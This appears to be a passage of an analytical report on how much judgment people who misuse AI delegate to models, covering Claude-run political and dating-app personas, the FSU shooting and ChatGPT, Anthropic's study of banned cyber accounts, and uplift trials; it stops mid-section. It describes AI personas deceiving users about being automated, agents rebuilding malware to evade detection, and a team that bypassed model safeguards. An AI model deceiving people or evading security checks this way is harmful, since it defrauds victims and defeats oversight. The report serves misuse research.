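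The choice to like, share, comment on or ignore a post scores 1. The political objectives limited this choice but didn't settle how an account should treat any particular post. Ignoring a post was also a real choice, because an account that comments on everything looks fake.

The operator chose the tone of at least one kind of reply in advance but left Claude to write the reply itself. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* reports that the accounts had instructions to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone accused them of being bots.

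On these scores, Claude made none of the strategic decisions and one to two (33–67%) of the three tactical ones, which were personas, engagement and the response to accusations. That share is higher than in the Central African case, even using that case's wider range of 0–50%, though the ranges overlap. The engagement choices count as one decision, no matter how many posts Claude judged.

The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operator preferred long-term engagement with moderate political views. The Central African operation could reach listeners daily through its radio station without leaving such decisions to a model.

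### Timing, persona and message in other campaigns

Posts can appear at all hours whether a model or a schedule decides when to publish them, so their timing is easy to misread. In a pro-Awami League campaign in Bangladesh, also among Anthropic's September cases, one operator wrote a program that had Claude produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube months ahead. The campaign ran with very little supervision, but the schedule determined when the videos were published. In the 2025 network, the model made comparable timing decisions as posts came in.

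The Bangladeshi operator may have delegated more of the message, however. Claude wrote at least 300 false stories, some accusing opponents of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style government. If the program supplied those accusations, Claude only filled in the details. But Claude chose the accusations itself if the program just named the opponents and asked for something "hot and aggressive", as the operator described the output. Anthropic's account doesn't show which happened, so the choice of accusations scores 0–1.

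A Kenyan operator delegated much less judgment to Claude. The operator decided on the core messages first, then had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous public opinion. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Claude supplied volume and a natural style, which is skill uplift.

In another case, people linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent impersonate a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. People chose the persona, but the model decided at least some of what it said. The group had a committee that approved content, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it saw live replies before they were sent. Waiting for approval mid-chat would have made the impersonation less convincing.

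### A dating-app fraud with a fixed price

The fraud described in Anthropic's September publication used a model on a far larger scale. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly two every second, so nobody could have approved each one.

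The studio still made the main strategic decisions. It decided to target users in the United States and wrote the false story into a system prompt, the standing text a model receives with every conversation. In that prompt, it instructed the personas never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each user through a fixed series of conversational stages. Nobody needed to select individual victims, because people downloaded the apps and chose profiles themselves.

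Software, rather than Claude, set the price by limiting matches and messages to a quota and charging in-app coins for more. Claude could not see this charging system from inside a conversation, whereas in the 2025 extortion case it had studied victims' finances to work out what to demand. A more engaging persona probably kept people paying for longer, so Claude may still have affected how much each victim lost.

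On this evidence, the choices of market, story and price all score 0. Claude chose what to say at each stage, which scores 1, and may also have chosen when to move to the next stage.

The real people on the apps complicate the count. The studio hired gig workers to make video calls and follow users on social media, which made the service look authentic. When these workers chatted, a weaker model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. That is level three on Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, where the machine narrows the options to a few and the person picks. But the studio paid by the message, which gave workers a strong incentive to tap quickly and little incentive to choose carefully.

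When a studio lets one of these workers choose a reply, it delegates that choice to a person rather than to AI. An analyst measuring how much judgment went to AI should record hired workers' choices in a separate column, or those choices will look like the operator's own.

Some of the most sensitive choices may have been left to the model because nobody thought about them. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including conversations with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. That decision scores 0 because it followed the studio's instructions. But if the instructions didn't cover illness, Claude decided what the persona said to a sick person.

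A recruitment fraud in Anthropic's 2025 publication shows that a scammer can use AI while delegating little judgment to it. The operators, posing as hiring managers, pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would, having already decided what to tell the victim. They also asked for interview questions and scenarios, which left Claude to decide part of the story.

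### Information, encouragement and advice before a shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The student accused of the attack has pleaded not guilty. The State Attorney's Office released more than 13,000 messages between the student and ChatGPT, and Orlando Weekly and WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) quote many of them. The quoted messages provide more detail than most criminal complaints, although reporters selected the passages.

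A chatbot could contribute to an attack in three ways that people often confuse. It could supply information about the world, encourage someone and so make them more willing to go ahead, or recommend one option over another. Only a recommendation can amount to delegated judgment, and only if the person leaves the choice to the model.

Most of the quoted messages from that morning are requests for information. About two hours before the shooting, the student asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. ChatGPT described a lockdown, national news coverage and condolences from the president. ChatGPT also answered the student's later questions about how many victims a shooting usually needs to get media attention, how to operate certain guns, and when the student union was busiest.

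The counterfactual test, which checks whether a different answer would have changed what the person did, works for recommendations but not for plain facts. If the student who asked about the student union was planning an attack, a different answer might have changed its timing. But a different bus timetable also changes when people leave home, and they haven't delegated that decision to the timetable. The student had already included a rule for choosing a time and asked only for a fact. An intruder who asks which stolen files "matter most" supplies no rule, so the model has to decide what makes a file matter.

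The answer about media attention is a harder case. ChatGPT gave a number, which it called unofficial, and a minute later the student asked about that many victims at FSU. The number appears to have come from the model and may have influenced how far the plan went. But the student had not asked how many people to attack, so had not left that choice to ChatGPT. The delegation share leaves out this kind of influence, even though it can matter a great deal.

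None of the messages quoted from that morning urges the student to attack anyone. WKMG ClickOrlando reports that in earlier conversations about mental health, ChatGPT sometimes suggested seeing a counsellor or contacting a crisis hotline. But encouragement can build up over a year of conversation, and selected excerpts can't rule that out. Even if ChatGPT did encourage the student to act, the student may not have left the decision to it.

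After answering a question about ammunition, ChatGPT asked what the student planned to use it for and offered to help recommend a gun or ammunition. In the quoted messages, this is the closest it came to advising on a choice. Orlando Weekly doesn't report whether the student accepted.

Prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the student on the type of gun and ammunition and on the time and place that would allow the most victims, according to *Attorney general investigates ChatGPT in FSU shooting* (Payne, 2026). *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) describes apparently the same material as information that ChatGPT gave. For the time and place, "information" fits the quoted messages better than "advised", because the student's own question named the student union. Prosecutors have the full record, which may contain exchanges that support "advised".

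On the published evidence, the decisions about whether, whom, where and when to attack all score 0, and the choice of weapon scores 0–1. The score for "whether" is somewhat more credible because the student consulted ChatGPT almost daily about matters such as clothes, haircuts and relationships, and had it draft messages to women. Someone with that habit might well have asked it whether to go through with an attack, but no published message shows the student doing so. Prosecutors trying to show that the chatbot helped would have good reason to mention such a message.

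A delegation share would be misleading here. One uncertain decision out of five gives a range of 0–20%, which a reader could take to mean that ChatGPT made up to a fifth of the decision to kill. The decision to attack outweighs every other choice on the list, and no reasonable set of weights would fix that. For violence, reporting each decision separately is better.

### OpenAI's answer and the legal dispute

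OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company says in WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* that it works continuously to improve how its safeguards detect harmful intent. In a Florida Phoenix article republished by Orlando Weekly, OpenAI also says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account believed to be the student's and passed the information to the police.

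That the answers were available elsewhere is relevant to uplift, but it doesn't show who made the choices. The claim that the answers were factual is more relevant to delegation. It fits most of the quoted exchanges, but it fits the offer to recommend a gun less well.

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The office cites a state law under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" someone in committing a crime may be as responsible as the person who commits it. Counselling sounds like advice on a choice, but aiding could include providing information or labour, so a criminal case against OpenAI would not have to show that ChatGPT decided anything.

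The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the plan and had no duty to alert anyone. The widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A court could rule on all of these points without deciding whether ChatGPT gave the student information or made a choice for the student.

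## Estimating delegation across many cases

Case studies can show that a model worked out a ransom or that a person chose which politicians to attack, but they can't show how common either is. An analyst needs hundreds of cases scored by the same rules to find out how often misusers let a model pick the victim, and whether they do so more often than they did a year ago. Nobody appears to have published such a collection. Anthropic has scored a large set of misuse cases for risk, and its researchers have built several measures of delegation for ordinary AI use.

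### What Anthropic counted in 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers excluded other accounts banned in that period if they didn't know enough about the activity to match it with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. They summarised what each remaining account had done, identified the techniques in the summary, and looked them up in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, across all 14 of the catalogue's tactics (broad purposes such as getting into a network or stealing data).

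Much of the activity was preparation. Claude helped 574 of the accounts (69%) develop tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one hacked machine to others on the same network.

The researchers also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence linking the account to known threats, efforts to avoid detection |
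| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can supply the requested harm, and an interface that can automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm attributable to the AI's part in the operation |

Traditional risk formulas multiply these three quantities, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them so that partial cases stay visible. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. The user means no harm, so multiplication would give a score of zero, but defenders would still want to know about the exploit. The drawback of adding is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

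The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. The researchers give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so the formula may account for part of that gap.

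### Why a high risk score doesn't mean much delegation

None of the three parts records who made the decisions. If an intelligence officer dictated every command to Claude Code during a break-in at a foreign ministry, the account would score near the top on all three parts, because the officer is skilled and clearly hostile, the tool can automate attacks, and the victim is real. Yet the officer would have delegated almost nothing. If a novice asked a chatbot whom to defraud and how, followed its advice at every step, and made no money, the account would score low even though the model made nearly every decision.

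The technique labels have the same gap. Guru and colleagues take the small number of lateral-movement accounts as a sign that misusers seldom use models for "real-time, adaptive decision-making" inside a victim's network. That inference is reasonable, since a misuser who never used Claude for lateral movement can't have let it choose the route through the network. But one who did may still have named every machine in advance. The 54 accounts are therefore a rough upper limit on how many delegated that one tactical choice to Claude, provided the summaries didn't miss any. The count doesn't show who chose the victims or set the ransoms.

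Counting techniques doesn't help either. The espionage campaign of November 2025 used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27). ATT&CK has no entries for an AI choosing a target itself, or for the AI-directed coordination and changes of course that set the campaign apart.

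Anthropic is discussing such additions with MITRE, the organisation that maintains the catalogue. New entries would help investigators notice agents that act without waiting for a person. Investigators could use them to measure delegation only if they also recorded whether the agent chose the new course of action or followed a rule in its instructions. The study's method makes this hard to recover afterwards, because a summary such as "moved to a second server and collected passwords" omits it, and an analyst would have to go back to the transcripts.

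### How much of the rise could come from detection

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. There were about 0.50 of these accounts for every low-risk one in the first half (33.5 ÷ 66.5) and about 1.28 in the second (56.1 ÷ 43.9). To explain the whole increase without any change in misusers, Anthropic's chance of catching and including a riskier account, relative to its chance for a low-risk one, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level.

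That could happen if Anthropic caught 10% of low-risk accounts throughout, but went from catching 20% of the riskier ones to catching 51%. Such a large improvement in half a year is possible. Other changes could also have raised the scores, so better detection needn't explain the whole rise.

The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the second half of the period, so the same request could score higher when sent to a stronger model. The study also included only accounts whose activity was detailed enough to label. Agent sessions tend to leave long records, so a move from chat to agents could bring more accounts into the study and reveal more about each.

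There is also some evidence of a real change. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks up the user accounts on a hacked system, rose by 8.9%, and those of automated removal of data rose by 6.2%. Observations of tool development fell by 12% and those of phishing by 8.6%. These figures don't depend on the scoring formula, and they suggest that somewhat more misusers were using Claude inside victims' networks. But they come from the same selected accounts, and the changes are small compared with the jump in risk. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. If many accounts scored just below the threshold for medium risk, a modest rise in their scores would have moved many of them above it.

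The problem will probably get worse because Anthropic says it is expanding its detection to catch the techniques associated with high scores. Next year's banned accounts may well score higher even if misusers behave as before. Anthropic could separate changes in detection from changes in behavior by running the old detectors on the new traffic and counting only the accounts they catch.

Even a rise that survived this check would be a rise in risk. An increase in delegation could be larger, smaller or absent.

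### From conversational help to unattended runs

The September 2026 publication addresses delegation more directly, because Anthropic arranges its cases by how independently the AI worked. In the least independent cases, operators used Claude as an engineering assistant to write malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools. In more independent cases, Claude ran commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most independent cases, groups of agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and stole data from several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with minimal supervision.

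Some of the unattended work was gathering and analysing public material, with no break-in. A Chinese-speaking espionage group ran 13 collection agents on a schedule, with no person in the loop. The agents downloaded material such as US military contract postings, and another workflow summarised and scored it in the style of an intelligence report.

Anthropic's main finding about judgment is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, remaining heavily involved in selecting targets, making money from what they found, and reviewing results. Several individual cases fit this finding. One Russian-speaking criminal, for example, kept a file for each target that set the scope of the attack before any agent started work. The agents then searched for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, and reported what worked. With similar techniques, this criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in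 roughly four days. The agents made the attacks fast, but the criminal's goal of getting access to an unreleased Claude model explains the choice of victims.

The Chinese-speaking group is a harder case. Its operators gave a reconnaissance workflow some types of target to start from, and each round's findings then added targets for the next without anyone having to choose them one by one. The automated scans covered governments in several regions, but when the operators broke into networks themselves, they concentrated on victims inside China. A person therefore probably decided whom to pursue, while the workflow selected at least some of the targets to examine. An analyst who recorded only "target selection: human" would omit the workflow's role.

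As in the 2025 extortion case, a model's heavy involvement does not show that it made the decisions. Anthropic does not report how many operators chose their targets unaided, how many picked from a model's list, or how many let the model choose.

These were the most notable cases of the period, and Anthropic says they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of delegation. But this selection makes the finding about retained decisions more interesting, because one would expect people running unusually advanced operations to let AI choose their targets, and most had not.

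### One espionage group at two points on the range

Anthropic places GTG-20006, the Russian group that had agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, at two points on the range. It uses the group as its example of an operation in which a person made each targeting decision. But it puts the group's scheduled jobs at the unattended end, because they renewed stolen access tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

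Both placements are correct because they describe different activities. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Scoring some of its decisions separately shows how much it delegated more clearly than either placement does.

| Decision | Class | Was a person directing at the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
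| Which organisations to attack | Strategic | Yes | 0 |
| Whom to send phishing messages | Tactical | Unclear | 0–1 |
| How to move through a victim's network | Tactical | Yes | 0–1 |
| When to renew stolen tokens | Tactical | No | 0, if a person set the schedule |
| Whether to rebuild a detected tool | Tactical | No | 0 |
| How to change the tool so that it escaped detection | Technical | No | 1 |

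The third and fourth columns don't match. Nobody was present for the last three decisions, yet two of them score 0 because a rule or a schedule had already settled them. A person was directing the movement through victims' networks, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the operator named each machine or told Claude to find a way to the mail server. So people may have delegated more judgment in the more closely supervised activity than in the unattended one.

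In the phishing row, Claude gathered information from public sources and built lists of people to target. Another complication is that who chose the recipients depends on how the operators used those lists. The operators made the choice if they checked each name against their own priorities, but if they sent messages to everyone listed, Claude in effect chose the recipients, even though people had chosen the organisations.

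With one row for each decision, an analyst can measure how often a model chose the target, the route, or the recipients. With one row for each group, the analyst would have to place GTG-20006 in the middle of the range, at the far end, or at an average of the two that matches none of its activity. Each operation should count equally in the average for a class, because otherwise one agent session with 500 technical decisions would outweigh a hundred short conversations.

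### Autonomy ratings from ordinary use

A study of hundreds of accounts would need a model to do most of the reading, and the closest existing method is the decision-by-decision classifier from Anthropic's coding study. A company could more easily apply the simpler ratings from three other projects to logs of misuse: the Economic Index, which rates autonomy, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and the work by Sharma and colleagues on people who hand personal decisions to a chatbot.

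| Project | What gets a rating | Scale | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Index | A conversation | 1 to 5 | 999,875 conversations, November 2025 | Average of 3.4 |
| Anthropic, agent study | One use of a tool by an agent | 1 to 10 | 998,481 tool uses, late 2025 to early 2026 | 3 to 4 for small, well-defined tasks, and up to 8.3 for some groups of actions |
| Sharma and colleagues | A conversation | None, mild, moderate, severe | 1.5 million conversations, December 2025 | Severe handing-over of personal decisions in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

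Anthropic checked the Economic Index's autonomy rating against a human's ratings and claims only "directional accuracy" for it, meaning that a higher rating usually reflects more delegation but the number isn't exact. The rating improved substantially when the classifier reasoned step by step before answering.

One result suggests that the rating captures something other than automation. Businesses that connect their software to Claude handed over a task with little discussion in 64% of their records, compared with 32% of consumer conversations, yet consumers gave Claude more autonomy on average. Many of the business tasks were probably routine and left little to decide.

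Changes in the average are harder to interpret. Anthropic found that users were giving Claude more autonomy in February 2026 than in November 2025. But over those three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, so the increase could reflect different users bringing different tasks. An average for misuse could shift for the same reason if, say, banned accounts came to include more fraudsters and fewer malware writers.

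In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) separated the two effects when comparing its products. Sessions in Claude Code rated 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from people making different things. Someone writing a blog post typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in chat or Cowork, but sent a single prompt in Claude Code. When the same class of model did the work, a gap of 0.26 points remained.

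Of the 832 banned accounts, 80% used Claude Code, so their average autonomy rating would probably exceed that of ordinary chat users even if criminals were no more inclined to delegate than anyone else. The fair comparison is with law-abiding Claude Code users doing similar work.

In the agent study, a low score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. The highest published score, 8.3, was for a group of actions involving credential theft and similar work disguised as legitimate software development. Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests, so the score isn't a reliable measure of how criminals use agents.

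The study has two other limits that would also apply to a study of misuse. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session, so an agent may look independent when a person is reviewing its work somewhere else. The sample also consists of individual tool uses, so a job that takes a thousand steps counts a thousand times as much as a job that takes one.

The part of the study that covers Claude Code does follow whole sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each step, they watched for trouble. An analyst who looked only at approvals in a misuse log might conclude that an experienced criminal had handed over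 control, when the criminal was supervising in a different way.

Claude's own pauses may be more useful. In ordinary use, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. In a misuse log, such pauses show where a model produced the options and a person chose, so an analyst looking for ratified decisions could start there.

Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring judgment as distinct from labour. One of their scales covers moral judgments that users leave to the model, and another covers actions that depend on the user's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development. An analyst of delegated judgment would want scales that mostly exclude routine programming, as these do.

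Its levels would need rewriting, though. A conversation is rated "severe" when the user hands over many decisions across different areas of life. An extortionist who let the model choose the victim, the threat and the sum to demand might be rated only "moderate", because all three decisions belong to one crime.

The validation also doesn't show how well the classifier distinguishes mild from moderate, the distinction an analyst would need most. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

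Researchers also can't apply these rates to misuse, because the first step of the analysis removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The reason given was that a model shouldn't empower such a person. However, the prompts behind the ratings are public, so an AI company could adapt them and run them on the conversations that this study left out.

Accuracy on one part of a classifier's task doesn't establish accuracy on the rest. In its coding study, Anthropic compared its labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed, and they matched in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. That is good evidence that the classifier can identify the kind of work that took place, but the same check can't be applied to delegation, because no automatic record shows who decided what the code should do.

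### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Any classifier will miss some cases and flag others wrongly. If researchers know how often it does each, they can correct their estimate of the overall rate, even though they can't tell which individual flags are wrong. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests.

Suppose a company runs a classifier on 10,000 misuse logs to find those in which the model chose the target. It flags 900 of them, or 9%. The company has also tried the classifier on logs that people had already labelled. There it flagged 80% of the true cases (its hit rate) and 5% of the others (its false-alarm rate). The flags are a mixture of the two:

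flagged share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, the true share is (0.09 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 5.3%. The model chose the target in roughly 533 logs, although the classifier flagged 900. About 427 of those flags were correct and about 473 were wrong. More than half were wrong because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the nearly 9,500 logs in which a person chose the target.

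The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate came from 200 labelled logs in which a person had chosen the target, and the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of them. With so few logs, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%, which would put the corrected share between about 8% and zero. With 2,000 such logs and 100 false alarms, the corrected share would be between about 4% and 6.4%, if the hit rate is right. A company measuring a rare kind of delegation should therefore spend much of its labelling effort on cases where the model did not decide.

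Ratified decisions, which the model proposes and the operator approves, require two corrected figures, as they do for a single operation. The company would first estimate the share of logs in which the model clearly chose the target. It would then estimate the share when logs in which the operator approved the model's proposed target are also counted. Each figure needs its own error rates, because recognising an approval is a different task from recognising a free choice.

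Researchers should also measure the classifier's error rates on misuse logs, since a classifier that is accurate on honest programmers' logs may misclassify those in which an intruder gives a cover story. To compare two periods, they need to run the same version of the classifier on both. Anthropic changed the model behind its Economic Index classifications between two editions and notes that different models can classify the same material differently, though it found the effects modest.

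Published studies seldom give enough information for outsiders to make the correction. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool uses in its agent study. In manual checks, its classifier was nearly always right when it labeled a tool use as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled tool uses as having involvement when there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, and without the false-alarm rate, readers can't tell whether the true figure is closer to 70% or 50%.

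### Banned accounts and all the other misusers

Even a perfect classifier would measure delegation only in the logs it was given. Suppose the 10,000 logs all came from banned accounts, and the corrected figure of 5.3% is right for them. The share among all misusers of that company's models could still be different, because the company may catch some kinds of misusers more often than others. If people who let the model choose a target are four times as likely to be caught as people who don't, the true share is about 1.4%. If they are a quarter as likely, it is about 18%.

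Misusers who delegate more judgment to a model could be easier or harder to detect than those who delegate less. Someone who asks which hospital would pay the largest ransom has stated a criminal aim plainly, which should make the account easy to detect, while an operator who has already chosen the hospital can ask for small pieces of harmless-looking code and never mention it. But safeguards target malware and intrusion, so a fraudster who asks whom to approach may not trigger them.

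Comparing accounts found in different ways could suggest the direction of the bias. Anthropic first identified the Central African radio operation, for instance, through a tip from outside investigators. If accounts found through tips showed about as much delegation as those found by automated safeguards, that would be mildly reassuring. But tips have their own bias, since outsiders tend to notice operations that reach the public.

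A rate per account can also differ from a rate per operator, because a group may use several accounts and several criminals may share one stolen key. Misusers who run open-weight models on their own computers have no account to ban, and they may delegate more or less than those who use a monitored service.

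## What experiments can show about delegated judgment

Records of real misuse seldom show what an operator would have done with different advice or none. In an experiment, researchers can control who gets a model and what the model is allowed to do. But most misuse experiments so far have measured uplift, and they reveal less about delegation than their designs might suggest.

The usual design is the uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to attempt the same task with or without an AI model, then compare how many succeed. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the model.

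Like other measures of uplift, the difference in success between people with and without a model doesn't show who made the decisions. If more people complete a hard laboratory project with a model, they may have learned from it how to handle cells properly, which is skill uplift. Or they may have followed its advice to abandon a failing experiment and start another. If they left that choice to the model, they delegated a tactical decision.

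### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus leading mid-2025 models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

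Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

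Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

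The researchers set the aim and the tasks, so they left no strategic decisions for a model to make. Participants still had many smaller decisions. They received objectives without instructions and had to make technical choices, such as which reagents to pick from an inventory that included irrelevant materials. They could often make the tactical choice of which task to work on next, too. The success rates don't show how many of these choices participants left to the models, but the researchers recorded the chats, so someone could still score them for delegation.

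People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were correct about as often as everyone else, and the models frequently gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. If participants copied those answers, they delegated technical decisions to the models without becoming more successful.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Much of what the novices lacked was probably technique that is easier to show than to describe. But models may have helped more at the start of a task, when people have to choose an approach and find out what they need. Advice about what to do could matter as much then as advice about how to do it, and a trial with two groups can't separate their effects.

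### Studies that score plans

Scoring written attack plans might seem a better way to study judgment, because a plan consists mostly of choices. The best-known early attempt is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. It tested models from the summer of 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Twelve teams of three people played malicious groups, and each team had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two models.

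Experts rated each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. Because an attack needs both parts to work, the researchers combined the ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations scores 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. Plans made with a model averaged 3.30, and those made without one averaged 3.52. With so few teams, a gap of 0.22 could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score on the scale.

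Each team's scenario already specified the attackers' aims, the location, the population to attack and the available resources, so the teams could not delegate the main strategic decisions to a model. The operational rating comes closer to measuring judgment than the biological rating does, but it measures how workable a plan is, whether the team or the model thought of it.

The most direct evidence about whether people or the model made the decisions came from an extra team, added because it was good at getting models to bypass their safeguards. Its plan scored highest, at 5.24, but didn't go through a review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. From the chat logs and conversations with the team, the researchers concluded that the plan's biology came mostly from careful reading of academic papers and that the central tactics didn't come from the model. An analyst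 who saw only the scores might have credited the model with both.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this study and a similar one by OpenAI were too limited to be conclusive. That was fair at the time, and newer models have made the results even less relevant.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger successor. It tested an unreleased model at Amazon with 527 people who had limited technical training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group planned an attack with a search engine, another with the model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one.

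Experts scored the plans' technical and operational quality separately, without knowing which plans had involved the model. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

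Scoring the two kinds of quality separately was useful because they often moved independently. In the chemical plans, for example, the researchers found no technical improvement, but the operational side of revised plans improved by nearly enough to count. A combined score could have hidden this difference. Still, the operational score doesn't measure delegated judgment, because a person can ask an AI how investigators usually catch people and then make every decision alone.

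The study also left out the strategic decisions. Its outline of a chemical or biological attack has eight steps, beginning with the choice of weapon type, agent and target. The researchers fixed all three and gave participants a one-page profile of the attacker they were playing, including the attacker's motives. That makes the plans easier to compare, but the study can't show whether people would have let the model pick a target.

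Another recent trial shows how much one participant can affect a small study of plans. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a bioweapon, with help from one of two models, Beam or Kimi K3. One person who used Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that person, the comparison might have looked quite different, and the person's skill could explain the score as well as the model could. The report acknowledges that the results aren't statistically significant.

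### A network attack with no person choosing the moves

In another kind of test, no human takes part and the model makes all the operational choices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, reports the most striking recent result. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network on which it tests whether models can carry out attacks. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had been reviewed and which had no deliberately planted way in.

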